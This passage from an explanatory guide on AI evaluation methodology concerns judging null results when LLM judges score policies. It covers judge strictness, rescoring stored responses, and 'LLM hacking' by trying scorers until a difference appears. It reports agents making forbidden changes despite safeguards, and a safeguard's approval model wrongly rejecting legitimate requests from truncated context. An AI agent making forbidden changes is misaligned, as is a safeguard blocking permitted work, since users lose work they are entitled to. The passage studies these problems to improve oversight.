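A stronger judge may find more failures only because it is stricter. When Im gave the airline's and shop's policy documents to GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct. A second scorer therefore needs the same checks as the first before a developer uses it to overturn a null result.

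*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a replacement judge on a fixed set of stored responses before adopting it. If the new judge can no longer distinguish those responses, the developer shouldn't use it. If it ranks them in a different order, the developer has to rescore everything, because adjusting the old scores can't restore the order. Subtracting a constant is enough only if all the scores have moved by that constant.

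Rescoring can also confirm earlier results. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) used a second judge to rescore 192,000 stored responses, and none of the 5,005 significant differences between training methods was significantly reversed. This is good evidence that those differences weren't peculiar to the first judge, but not evidence about differences the first judge missed, because the check covered only comparisons that were already significant.

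Reading the stored responses may reveal a cause that the scores don't show. Im also tested safeguards meant to stop agents from making forbidden changes, and found no significant reduction in those changes. In the records of two episodes, the safeguard's approval model rejected legitimate requests because it saw only a shortened version of the conversation, with the relevant facts cut. Im didn't measure how often this happened, but a developer who had seen only the rates of forbidden changes might have concluded that such safeguards don't work.

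### Trying scorers until one finds a difference

A developer who expected an improvement may be tempted to keep changing the judge or its prompt until a difference appears. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) calls the errors that such choices produce "LLM hacking". The study used 18 language models and varied prompts to label texts for 37 social-science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no effect according to human labels, and at least one hid the effect for 98.1% of those that had one. A developer who hopes to show that a new policy is no more harmful than the old one could therefore choose a scorer that misses a real increase in harm.

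The first figure may somewhat overstate the rate of false findings. Baumann and colleagues counted a hypothesis as having no effect when the human labels showed no significant effect, so some of the "false" effects may be real but small. The result still shows how much conclusions can vary with the choice of model and prompt.

Even when nobody selected the result, the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the models missed real effects more often than they found false ones. Those misses are a good reason to doubt a null result, but the developer should choose the second scorer for its performance on known differences and human labels, before seeing how it scores the two policies. If the developer has already tried several scorers, a fair test needs new responses and, ideally, blind human labels.

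### What to report with a null

A reader can judge a null only if the report includes the following:

- The observed difference, its 95% interval, and the number of prompts and responses.
- The judge's sensitivity and specificity on each policy, with intervals and the number of human labels behind them.
- The corrected difference and its interval, with the method of correction and whether both policies shared the same error rates.
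- The smallest true difference that the comparison had a good chance of detecting.
- The equivalence margin, if the report claims that the policies are equally good, with the reason for choosing it and evidence that the developer chose it in advance.
- The KL divergence of each policy from the starting policy, and the settings used to sample responses.
- The results of blind human comparisons and of every scorer tried, including those that the developer rejected.
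- The number of training runs per method.

The number of runs matters because one run of each method compares only two policies, and another run might give a different result. Singh repeated a comparison of two compression methods with five random samples of the data they use. In 5 of 8 combinations of model and test, changing the sample reversed which method did better.

The developer should also release the stored responses, where this is safe, so that others can rescore them. For the running example, an accurate summary would be: "The judge flagged policy A's responses 3.5 percentage points more often than policy B's (95% interval −0.3 to 7.3). If the judge has the same error rates on both policies, the true difference is about 10 points (−1.1 to 21.1). With 500 responses per policy, the true difference would have to be at least about 16 points for us to have an 80% chance of detecting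 it, so we can't conclude that the policies are equally safe."
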